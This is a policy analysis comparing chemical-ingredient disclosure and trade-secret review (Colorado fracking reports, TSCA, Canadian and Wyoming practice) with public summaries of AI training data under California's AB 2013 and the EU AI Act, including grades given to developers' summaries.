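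Open-FF's 39% is the share of wells that had a list on the public website, while Murphy's 97% describes how far operators had met their duty to report. The regulator's annual report repeats Murphy's figure but does not give the number of wells or companies it covers. The increase was probably large, but not necessarily 58 percentage points. The 97% also does not show whether each list was complete.

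The threat of fines may have helped. The disclosure law itself sets no penalty, but the lowest rate in the state's oil and gas rules is $200 a day for each violation. Horwitt estimated that at that rate, operators could owe at least $37 million if they were responsible for all the delays. The warning letters seem to have been enough for most companies.

Colorado's experience suggests that a legal duty gives a disclosure format two advantages that FracFocus lacked. Colorado officials could demand a missing list because its absence was a violation, whereas a FracFocus form with a secret ingredient was usually lawful, so a regulator had no reason to send a letter about it. The duty also applied to suppliers, so operators could no longer blame a gap on a supplier that had not told them what was in its product. Even so, for almost two years many companies ignored the duty or the state failed to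 publish their reports, until campaigners counted the gaps.

A disadvantage of Colorado's format is that the list doesn't show when a supplier has failed to report a chemical, whereas a withheld ingredient still takes up a line on a FracFocus form. Outsiders can look for gaps only by comparing Colorado's list with another source, as Open-FF did.

### Banned chemicals

The new reports soon revealed possible violations of another rule. Since January 2021, Colorado has banned certain additives from fracking fluid because they would be especially dangerous in a spill. In the two months before Capital & Main's investigation appeared, the regulator notified ten companies of alleged violations involving 1,4-dioxane (a carcinogen), 2-butoxyethanol, and a blue dye. Capital & Main, working with researchers from Open-FF and the FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that analyses oil and gas data, found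 that the notices covered dozens of wells.

Not all of these were real violations, since the companies and the regulator agreed that the dye was listed by mistake. Four companies said they had listed the banned chemicals in error, and Chevron's subsidiary PDC Energy denied using any. Laramie Energy said its chemical might be a contaminant from a manufacturing process. But Kerr McGee, a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, said it had found a banned chemical in use, stopped the operation and reported itself. The other cases depend on investigations that the notices require the companies to conduct.

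The state's lists also contain chemicals that do not appear on FracFocus. Capital & Main found 30 at a single site in Weld County. Horwitt gives acrylamide, formaldehyde and naphthalene as examples from other sites. Some of these may once have been trade secrets, and others may be missing because a company filled in the form badly.

The state's lists added less new information about other chemicals. Capital & Main reported that operators had used quaternary ammonium compounds, which may harm reproduction and development, at 59 locations over 15 months. Tracey Woodruff, a reproductive-health researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, said she was "really shocked". But Trickey and colleagues had already found that 27% of FracFocus forms from 2016 to 2018 named a compound of this kind.

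### The dispute over drilling fluids

Companies drill a well before they fracture it, and they use different chemicals to cool and lubricate the drill bit. The Colorado regulator does not require them to report those chemicals. Campaigners object that this leaves out a stage with a high risk of contamination, because the drill passes through aquifers before the company lines the hole with steel and cement.

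The disagreement is about the law's definition of "downhole operations" as "oil and gas production operations that are conducted underground". Kristin Kemp, a spokesperson for the regulator, noted that the law does not define production operations, but said production generally begins after a company has drilled and completed the well. Quentin Young replied in an opinion column, *Colorado oil and gas companies still get away with secrecy*, that drilling a hole must be a downhole operation. Meg Froelich, who co-sponsored the law, also said it covers drilling fluids.

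The text gives each side some support. In its opening statement, the legislature mentions chemicals used in "the drilling and stimulation" of wells, which favours Froelich. The examples in the definition of a chemical product (additives, base fluids and fracturing fluids) all come from fracking, which favours Kemp. A weakness in Kemp's argument is that fracking is normally part of completing a well. If production started only after completion, the law would not cover fracking either, and the regulator accepts that it does.

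Horwitt found that operators in Colorado had reported only the products that also appeared on FracFocus, which suggests that they left out all drilling chemicals. If Froelich is right, most lists that the regulator counts as compliant may be incomplete. Many would also have been due months earlier, since drilling at the wells in Horwitt's count began a median of almost 240 days before fracking.

Ohio and West Virginia already require companies to disclose drilling chemicals, and records there include substances that Colorado bans from fracking fluid. Those records show that companies can report drilling chemicals, but they do not prove that Colorado's drillers use the same substances. Kemp said the agency was discussing the costs and benefits of a wider requirement with interested groups. Froelich said the legislature might need to pass another bill to clarify the law's scope.

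## Public summaries of AI training data

Colorado requires suppliers to name every chemical but lets them keep the exact amounts secret. California and the European Union require much less of AI developers, whose public summaries describe the training data in general terms and can leave most of it unnamed.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that developers have released to Californians since January 2022. Developers must post their documentation before releasing a new or substantially modified system. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law seems to apply to any company that materially changes someone else's model, as well as to the makers of large models.

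The documentation must include a "high-level summary" that covers twelve items. The statute's current wording is in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The table lists these items next to the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a page of five short paragraphs that covers all the company's systems. A token is a word or part of a word.

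| What the developer must post | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points (ranges allowed) | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
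| Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data | Some may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | No direct answer, beyond the mention of partners |
| Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | Some may |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | It used "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
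| When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

The statute exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft in national airspace, as well as defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets and sets no penalty. The attorney general could probably still sue under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. The statute leaves "high-level" undefined, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified a specific dataset.

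Anthropic's Californian document is longer and goes through the items one by one, but the writer Tyler Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it falls short of the statute. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. He is probably right that the figure misleads, because Anthropic later told European readers that it had trained one model, Claude Opus 5, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company gave no date for its first use of the data. It referred readers to each model's technical report for the collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the report on Claude Opus 4.7. He still thinks Anthropic's document may be the best of its kind, and describes OpenAI's and xAI's as similarly vague.

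### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. They must use a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement also covers open-source developers.

The form has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the size of the training data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer also describes the languages in the data and states when it last collected any. The second section covers the sources of the data. The third covers the removal of illegal content and the steps the developer took to respect copyright owners who had opted out of text and data mining.

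| Kind of source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if the public already knows them, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer scraped | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, a description of the content, and a list of the largest domains |
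| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as scanned books or human ratings | A description in words |

The table also shows that the Commission accommodated trade secrets by requiring more detail about sources that are already public than about private ones, so a developer does not have to file a secrecy claim to protect a private dataset. California's legislature similarly decided in advance which facts about fracking could never be secret.

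The most demanding requirement is that developers list the top 10% of all the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain outside the list.

A developer that scraped five million domains would list 500,000 of them and could leave out the other 4.5 million. An illustrator who posts on a large art-sharing site would probably find that site on the list, but the list would not show whether the crawler had taken her drawings. If she had published them on her own small site, the developer could probably leave that site out.

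The rule is also unclear in places. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over how to measure the size of domains and whether developers should rank them separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or all together. A ranking by file size would favour video sites over newspapers.

The duty began on August 2, 2025. A developer must publish the summary by the day it puts a new model on the EU market, and must update it if further training changes the content. For models already on the market when the duty began, the deadline is August 2, 2027, and developers may leave gaps if they explain them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

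Enforcement started on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer used any particular work.

### A late start

Most large developers ignored the duty to publish summaries until enforcement approached. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions of their data in the technical notes for their models.

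The large companies' summaries appeared in the summer of 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated July 2, at least seven months after the company put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, are both dated July 8. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before fines became possible. These companies seem to have responded to the threat of fines, as the Colorado drillers did when they filed after a warning letter. The companies have also become more punctual. OpenAI, for example, dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before it put the model on the market.

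No official register of the summaries exists, as Kieran Maynard, who collects them, has pointed out, so outsiders have to search for them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps the fullest count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes summaries that the researchers found almost by accident, on pages far from the model's own documentation. The lab has since found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models that it believes need one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The figure of 46 is preliminary because one summary can cover several versions of a model. The lab also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

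### What a reader learns about data sources

The table compares four developers' answers about their training data sources. OpenAI's answers come from its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's come from its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
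|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None | None |
| Main websites scraped | Categories, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | Categories, such as reference and mathematics sites | Categories: educational, government, legal and research sites | Categories, almost the same as OpenAI's |
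| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list of Google's crawlers | "xAI Web Crawler" |
| Collection period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a cut-off date, January 2025 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model, none named | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models | xAI's own models, including Grok |
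| Other sources | Material that OpenAI and its vendors created | "Acquired physical texts" | Data from Google's business operations and workforce | Material that xAI and others created |

None of the four named any website it had scraped, although the form requires a list. In August the AI Accountability Lab found no developer that had done so. Its researchers give the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. A Reddit user cannot tell from Anthropic's summary whether the site was a source.

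The crawler's name is the most useful answer for a website owner, who can add it to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers respect this file, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". Adding the name protects only against future collection. Mistral, a French developer, gave no crawler name, so a site owner could not use its summary to request that protection.

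Some answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI's summary gives a crawling period that begins in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The date may refer to the age of the pages or to data that others collected, but the summary doesn't explain it. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to check that their documents are internally consistent before the AI Office does.

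Even the form's yes-or-no questions produced unclear answers. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither box and added a third, "Other", followed by a paragraph about partnerships. It answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. The "no" may be literally correct, because nobody could have used GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI trained it. But a ChatGPT user who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on ChatGPT conversations.

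The European form did bring out one fact that Johnston thought Anthropic had left out in California. In 2024 the company hired a manager to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but Johnston found no sign of this in its California disclosure, which mentioned only web data and data from outside suppliers. The European form asks separately about other sources, including offline material that the developer has digitized, and Anthropic answered that part of its data came from "acquired physical texts". An author still can't learn which books the company bought, but the specific question got a more informative answer than California's open-ended one.

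Developers' descriptions of the languages in their data vary a good deal in usefulness. Anthropic named Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages with smaller amounts of data. OpenAI and xAI used the same sentence for two competing models, claiming "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". A company choosing a model for customers in Latvia cannot tell from that sentence which of the two would serve it better.

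### Grades and scores

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a marking scheme for the European summaries, with 242 checks grouped by section of the form. Each check concerns either transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) or usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). The AI Accountability Lab uses the scheme to grade each summary from A+ to F.

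| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |

The grades measure how well a company filled in the form. The graders cannot compare the answers with the training data, so a summary could get a good grade and still omit a source. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* credits Anthropic with describing its crawlers properly but marks it down for saying too little about what they collected.

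The high marks for Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a developer can complete the form well. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without harming its business, because both organizations build their models from openly available data and had little to hide, much like the first companies to volunteer for FracFocus.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on a broader measure of openness since 2023, most recently in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They use indicators, which are specific facts that a company could disclose about its data, its model or the model's use. They score each company out of 100 and then give it a chance to clarify its practices. For this edition they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports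 for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in method, because the researchers changed the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. But the project's website reports that training data remained a weak area, as in both earlier editions. Companies scored poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to the top two.

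The Index came out in December 2025, before the large developers had published their European summaries, so it cannot show whether the law made a difference. A high score on the Index also doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish European summaries. IBM had by far the best score, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find a summary for any of four newer IBM models that it thinks need one.

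### Why a dataset is harder to name than a chemical

The CAS number 67-56-1 identifies methanol, regardless of who made it or when. A regulator can search for the number, and a laboratory can test for the substance. No comparable registry exists for training data. Some public datasets have their own web page or identifier, but private collections and a developer's own crawls usually do not.

Even a well-known dataset's name can be ambiguous, because datasets change. Common Crawl releases a new crawl every month or two, and the AI Accountability Lab complains that most developers who list it do not give the version. A publisher that knew the version could search the archive's public index for its own pages. Books3, a set of pirated books that several developers used, went offline after complaints from rightsholders, and the lab found that companies rarely explain what they do when a dataset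 disappears.

Two developers can start with the same crawl and keep very different pages after filtering. The European form treats a filtered dataset as the same dataset as the original. This stops companies from splitting a large collection into small, unnamed pieces, but it also means that two models with the same entry may have very little training text in common.

The sources also overlap. A newspaper article might reach a developer through Common Crawl, its own crawler, a licensed archive, and a forum post where a user pasted it. A publisher that blocks one of these routes may not keep the article out of the model. OpenAI writes that it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets, where the signal is available. In answering the same question, Anthropic mentions only its own crawler.

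Finally, one name can cover a great deal of material. The proprietary line for the foaming agent SUPERMAX on some fracking forms may have stood for 19 chemicals, while "Common Crawl" stands for billions of pages. Including a collection this large can also leave others unnamed, because the European form requires a name only for datasets that make up more than 3% of a developer's public data of the same type. If a developer used 12 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 360 billion tokens. A collection of three million books, at about 100,000 tokens each, would fall below it and could go unnamed.

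### When the class is not enough

A chemical's generic class can partly replace its name because similar molecules often do similar harm. With training data, the harm may come from a single item, such as one picture that a photographer never licensed.

Small amounts of data can also cause other harms. A few medical records could expose a patient's illness, and a few leaked test questions could make a model look more capable than it is. Johnston would have liked AB 2013 to require developers to disclose whether their data included child sexual abuse images, information about biological weapons or the tests used to evaluate models. Each of these could be a tiny part of a vast dataset. Google's summary specifically mentions child abuse material when it discusses removing illegal content, while xAI's refers only to filters, keyword rules and classifiers.

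A general description can answer questions about kinds of data, such as whether a model was trained on much Breton text or whether a company trains on its users' conversations. The existing summaries are most useful for these questions. To find a particular picture or book, a person would need to search the data or ask the developer. The Commission's voluntary procedure for questions about domains comes closest to this, but it covers websites rather than individual works.

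### Too vague or too revealing?

Whether the summaries are too vague depends partly on their purpose. An analysis for a California Assembly committee stated that AB 2013 would let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. The European summary has the more demanding aim of helping people enforce their legal rights, and critics say it fails to do so. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) objected to the form as soon as it appeared, because journalists had asked for much more detail. After companies published their summaries, the AI Accountability Lab concluded that most companies were treating them as a formality.

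The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office will not settle copyright disputes, and that a rightsholder must still show in a national court that the developer used the work. A summary that names no websites gives the rightsholder almost no evidence of that use.

The summaries are not much better for customers. Maynard observes that the top size band, which begins at 10 trillion tokens, puts Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same class as a much smaller model with three billion parameters.

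Developers reply that the details are valuable. Goodwin describes the selection, mixing and cleaning of data as a company's "secret recipe". This is a good argument against publishing the exact mix, which neither California nor the EU requires, but a weaker one against naming sources. A company could list its domains alphabetically, as Colorado lists chemicals, without revealing how much data it took from each. Open Future argues that developers draw on much the same public web, so their lists would look nearly identical.

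The lists could still reveal an obscure archive, but the harm would probably be small because competitors would know most of the names. Companies also wouldn't have to disclose their methods. For example, the Institute for Law & AI says a developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without describing the technique.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the vagueness in these summaries than fear of competitors does. The Law Society of Ireland notes that the European rules may expose developers to legal claims, and Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. The maximum European fine would be less than that for any company with an annual turnover below $50 billion. Such a company might rather risk the fine than publish a list that many plaintiffs could use.

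The fear that detailed summaries would invite lawsuits is not a trade-secret argument, because evidence that a company copied a book without permission is embarrassing for reasons that have little to do with competitors. Withholding details hasn't prevented lawsuits either, since Reddit sued Anthropic before the company had published a summary. Large plaintiffs can afford to sue first and learn through court discovery what a developer took. An illustrator usually cannot, so she loses most when a summary doesn't list the websites used.

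## Who reviews secrecy claims

No official decides whether the details missing from an AI developer's public summary are trade secrets. Under chemical law, an agency can review secrecy claims routinely or only when somebody objects, or a court can decide them.

TSCA, the main US chemical law, had almost no routine review of secrecy claims for its first forty years. Congress introduced routine review in 2016, and EPA has since published counts of its decisions.

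### Forty years of unexamined claims

Under TSCA, a company must notify EPA before it starts making a new chemical. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that, according to EPA, about 95% of these notices contained information the company claimed as confidential. EPA suspected that some claims were unjustified but lacked the staff to challenge many of them. It challenged about 14 a year, mainly claims that covered health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims.

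EPA picked those 14 because they looked doubtful, so we can infer little from them about the rest. In a more systematic pilot programme in 1990, EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a large batch of health and safety submissions, and in every case the company dropped or narrowed its claim. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes the pilot, drawing on the 1992 report for EPA that also compared TSCA with EPCRA. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, considers the result proof of widespread abuse. It is strong evidence about health and safety studies, which TSCA largely bars companies from keeping secret, but weaker evidence about claims for formulas or production methods.

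One company in the pilot had hidden both its own name and the chemical's, and the reason it gave was unrelated to competition. It said that the health effect in its study was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" until it had done more research.

Companies had little reason to limit their secrecy claims, since they could often make one by ticking a box and faced no penalty if it was false. An EPA employee who wrongly released confidential information could be prosecuted. To overturn a claim, staff had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them, ask for permission to publish, persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial, and then wait 30 days in case the company sued.

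EPA's new-chemical notices provide better evidence than the EPCRA totals on whether requiring written justification reduces secrecy claims. Until 1982, companies had to justify a claim when they made it, and about 70% of the notices from 1979 to 1982 kept the chemical's identity secret. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92% by 1990. The requirement probably deterred some claims, although most notices still included one.

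The 1982 change explains only part of the rise. Secrecy claims also became more common in companies' notices of substantial risk, which the change did not cover, from 15–18% of notices in 1983–85 to 48% in 1990. Companies were probably learning that EPA rarely objected.

### Routine review since 2016

Since Congress amended TSCA in June 2016, companies have had to justify most secrecy claims when they file them. EPA must decide within 90 days on every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on at least a quarter of the other claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

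EPA reviews every fourth submission that contains a claim for something other than a chemical's identity. Its staff first check the paperwork, which must include a certification, written reasons, a public copy and, if the chemical's identity is claimed as secret, a generic name that describes its structure. Then they consider whether the reasons justify secrecy. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns companies that simply asserting a loss of competitive advantage is not enough.

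If EPA rejects a claim, it must explain why in writing and wait 30 days before publishing the information. The company can appeal to a federal district court during that time. The procedure gives the public no matching right to appeal when EPA approves a claim.

Congress exempted some secrecy claims from both justification and review, including claims for the full composition of a mixture and the percentages of its ingredients. These claims are among the most likely to be valid, so the exemption lets reviewers spend their time on weaker ones. An AI law could similarly exempt claims for the exact proportions of a training mixture while requiring review of claims for the names of sources.

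The amendments also require EPA to assign a unique identifier to each chemical whose identity it agrees to keep secret, and this code appears on every document about the chemical. A reader who finds the same code on a toxicity study and a production report knows that both concern the same substance, even without its name. Training datasets have no equivalent code. If developers had to label each private dataset with a permanent code, outsiders could at least see when a developer had used the same one in successive models.

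### What EPA decided

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between June 22, 2016 and April 1, 2025. This is the latest count available, and EPA last updated the page in August 2025. A case usually concerns one chemical in one submission and can contain several claims.

EPA had made final determinations in 10,693 cases. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 of them, denied every one in 3,042, and split its decision in 1,168. It therefore denied at least part of what companies wanted to keep secret in 39% of the cases.

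The TSCA denial rate is the best available estimate of how often secrecy claims fail when an official reviews them, but it cannot be applied directly to fracking forms or AI training data summaries. TSCA claimants had to give reasons, so claims that say only "proprietary" might fail more often. On the other hand, some of the 3,042 denials may have been for missing paperwork rather than because the information was never secret.

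Earlier counts were very different. EPA released its first list of decisions in December 2019, and Denison analysed it soon afterwards in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency under TSCA*. An archived EPA page shows where things stood in June 2020.

| Count | Decided cases | Approved in full | Split | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 667 | 609 (91%) | 43 (6%) | 15 (2%) |
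| June 2020 | 1,581 | 882 (56%) | 97 (6%) | 602 (38%) |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 6,483 (61%) | 1,168 (11%) | 3,042 (28%) |

The number of pending cases is harder to establish. EPA reports 17,364 cases still under review in 2025, 10,693 decided, and 6,814 closed without a determination because, for example, the claims were exempt or the company withdrew them. These add up to 34,871, but EPA gives a total of 25,027 cases subject to review. In the June 2020 count, the same categories added up exactly to the total.

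EPA's total of 25,027 cases implies that only 7,520 were pending, but its pending figure implies that it had received almost 10,000 more cases than that total. The agency warns that it may need to correct its figures but does not explain the gap. Even 7,520 pending cases would be nearly four times the 1,994 pending in 2020.

### Why denials rose

Almost all of the change came between the first two counts. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 914 additional decisions, of which 587 (64%) were full denials. The rate fell to 27% among decisions added after June 2020.

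EPA has not explained the jump, and its published reasons help little. Denison found that EPA used the same sentence to justify 608 approvals on the first list, saying that the submission met the legal requirements and that the company had adequately supported its claims. EPA also gave a stock reason for the few denials, that some of the information was already public.

Part of the answer may be an April 2019 ruling in which a federal appeals court agreed with the Environmental Defense Fund that EPA had to consider whether competitors could discover a chemical's identity by reverse engineering. Denison complained that the first list of decisions did not mention this test. If EPA began to apply it seriously afterwards, more claims would have failed. The ruling also led EPA to require extra information from companies that wanted to keep chemical identities secret on its national inventory,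 which confused some of them.

The first list may also have been unrepresentative. EPA can approve a straightforward claim quickly, but it has to explain a denial in writing and allow time for an appeal, so denials could have taken longer to reach the list. In that case, the 91% approval rate made EPA look more lenient than it was.

The jump came before EPA changed how it counts cases, so that change cannot explain it. Since August 2021, EPA has usually counted a submission that covers several chemicals as several cases. This makes the 2025 percentages harder to interpret, because a single defective filing for 50 chemicals could add 50 denials.

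EPA's approvals can be unsound even when its denial rate is rising. Denison found at least 23 notices of substantial risk in which EPA had let companies hide the chemical's identity, and argued that the law barred this for chemicals already on the market. In another approved submission, the public copy of an eight-page safety sheet was a single blank page. EPA's short, repetitive reasons make such decisions hard to check. A review system should publish enough about each decision, such as the kind of information withheld and the test it passed, for outsiders to spot errors like these.

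### The cost of falling behind

EPA also had to review older secrecy claims for chemicals on its national inventory, which lists the substances in US commerce. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Review of CBI Claims* (2025) reports that the review covers more than 4,805 substances in 5,787 submissions, many of them complicated. EPA extended the original deadline of February 2024 twice, to February 2026, the latest date the law allows.

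Technical problems and a lack of funding caused some of the delay. A few submissions were so large that they caused computer problems, and reviews stopped for about nine months while technical staff dealt with more urgent work. Congress did not provide the money EPA had asked for, so the agency could not keep enough reviewers or pay contractors to repair its systems. In 2024, EPA sent companies only 254 of 520 final decisions because of further technical problems.

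Information stays secret while a claim is pending, so a regulator that falls behind gives weak claims the same protection as good ones, at least temporarily. A legislature could instead make information public if the agency misses its deadline, but then companies would lose valid secrets because of agency problems such as broken software. A less drastic remedy, raised in the 1992 report, is to charge a fee for each claim and spend it on reviewers. The fee would also discourage companies from making claims they do not need.

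### Secrecy that expires

Secrets lose value as competitors catch up or products disappear, but before 2016 a TSCA claim could last indefinitely. In the 1990s EPA considered making companies renew their claims but did not do it. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that renewal would not be disruptive if it came five years or more after the original claim. In 2016 Congress required renewal after ten years.

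The first claims reached that limit on June 22, 2026. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. EPA notifies the company through its online filing system and posts a public list of expiring claims. The notice must come at least 60 days before the claim expires.
2. The company asks for an extension at least 30 days before the expiry date and explains why the information should remain secret.
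3. EPA decides within 30 days. It has to review every request, with no sampling.
4. If the company does not ask, the claim lapses without further notice.

For a chemical's identity, the ten years run from the first claim that EPA approved for that substance. According to EPA, a later filing by any company does not restart the period. Otherwise, companies could keep a name secret indefinitely by mentioning it in a new document every few years.

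The burden will grow quickly. The first list had 294 claims, according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), because it covered only claims from the summer of 2016. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reports that EPA expects several thousand submissions to reach their time limit by the end of 2027. If the agency fails to send a notice or review a request in time, it will keep the information secret until it has done so.

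Expiry is useful mainly because it removes claims that nobody cares about any more, without an official having to judge them. Its effect on claims that companies renew depends on how closely EPA examines the renewals. For information other than a chemical's identity, a company may ask EPA to rely on the reasons it gave in the original filing. A reviewer in 2026 could therefore approve ten more years of secrecy based on a 2016 explanation, even if the market has changed completely.

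Ten years of secrecy would be far too long for most AI training data. xAI released the first version of Grok in 2023 and had reached Grok 4.5 by July 2026. Once nobody uses a model any more, its training data sources are probably worth much less to a competitor, but they could still interest an author who suspects copying. A limit of two or three years would suit these secrets better, and developers could renew it for a private archive they still rely on.

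### Canada checks the safety sheet too

Under Canada's Hazardous Materials Information Review Act, a supplier that wants to leave an ingredient off the safety sheet it gives to workplaces must file a claim with the federal government, pay a fee, and renew the claim every three years. It may sell the product while officials consider the claim. The safety sheet carries the claim's registry number in place of the secret, so a worker can see that something is missing and that the government knows what it is.

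A screening officer examines the claim and checks the whole safety sheet against the law's requirements, using the full list of ingredients. An independent commission ran the system until 2013, when Health Canada, the federal health department, took it over.

The commission upheld nearly all the secrecy claims it reviewed, but it found errors on most of the safety sheets, often several per sheet. These included missing or inaccurate information about toxicity and first aid, which the commission could order the supplier to correct. For someone who handled the product every day, those corrections probably mattered more than the name of the secret ingredient.

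Canada's approval rate is much higher than EPA's 61%, but the rates alone don't show which agency was stricter. The fee and the certainty of review may have discouraged weak claims in Canada, or Canadian officers may have been easier to satisfy. The two systems also cover different information, since a TSCA submission can contain claims about customers, production volumes and much else.

It is efficient for the officer who reviews a secrecy claim to check the public summary too, because the officer already has the secret information. An AI regulator reviewing whether a dataset's name is a trade secret could check at the same time whether the developer's public summary describes that dataset fairly.

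### Review when someone objects

Review on request costs an agency much less, because the agency examines only claims that people care enough to dispute. But people must know a claim exists, have the right to object, and be able to pay for the dispute. Under EPCRA, the public has filed only two petitions, both more than thirty years ago. Wyoming's fracking rule led to a more determined challenge.

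Companies could ask the supervisor of the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission to treat ingredients as trade secrets. Environmental groups, including the Powder River Basin Resource Council, thought he approved these requests too readily. They requested the withheld names under the state's public records law and sued when he refused. Halliburton joined the case to keep the ingredients of its products secret.

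In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court held that the trial court had used the wrong test when it upheld the commission's supervisor's refusal to release records. The trial court had asked only whether he acted reasonably. Under the public records law, a judge must decide independently, based on evidence, whether the information is a trade secret, and the official who withholds a record must justify doing so.

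The court also adopted a narrow definition of a trade secret from federal freedom-of-information cases. The definition covers a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. A customer list could be a trade secret in an ordinary business dispute but would not meet this test.

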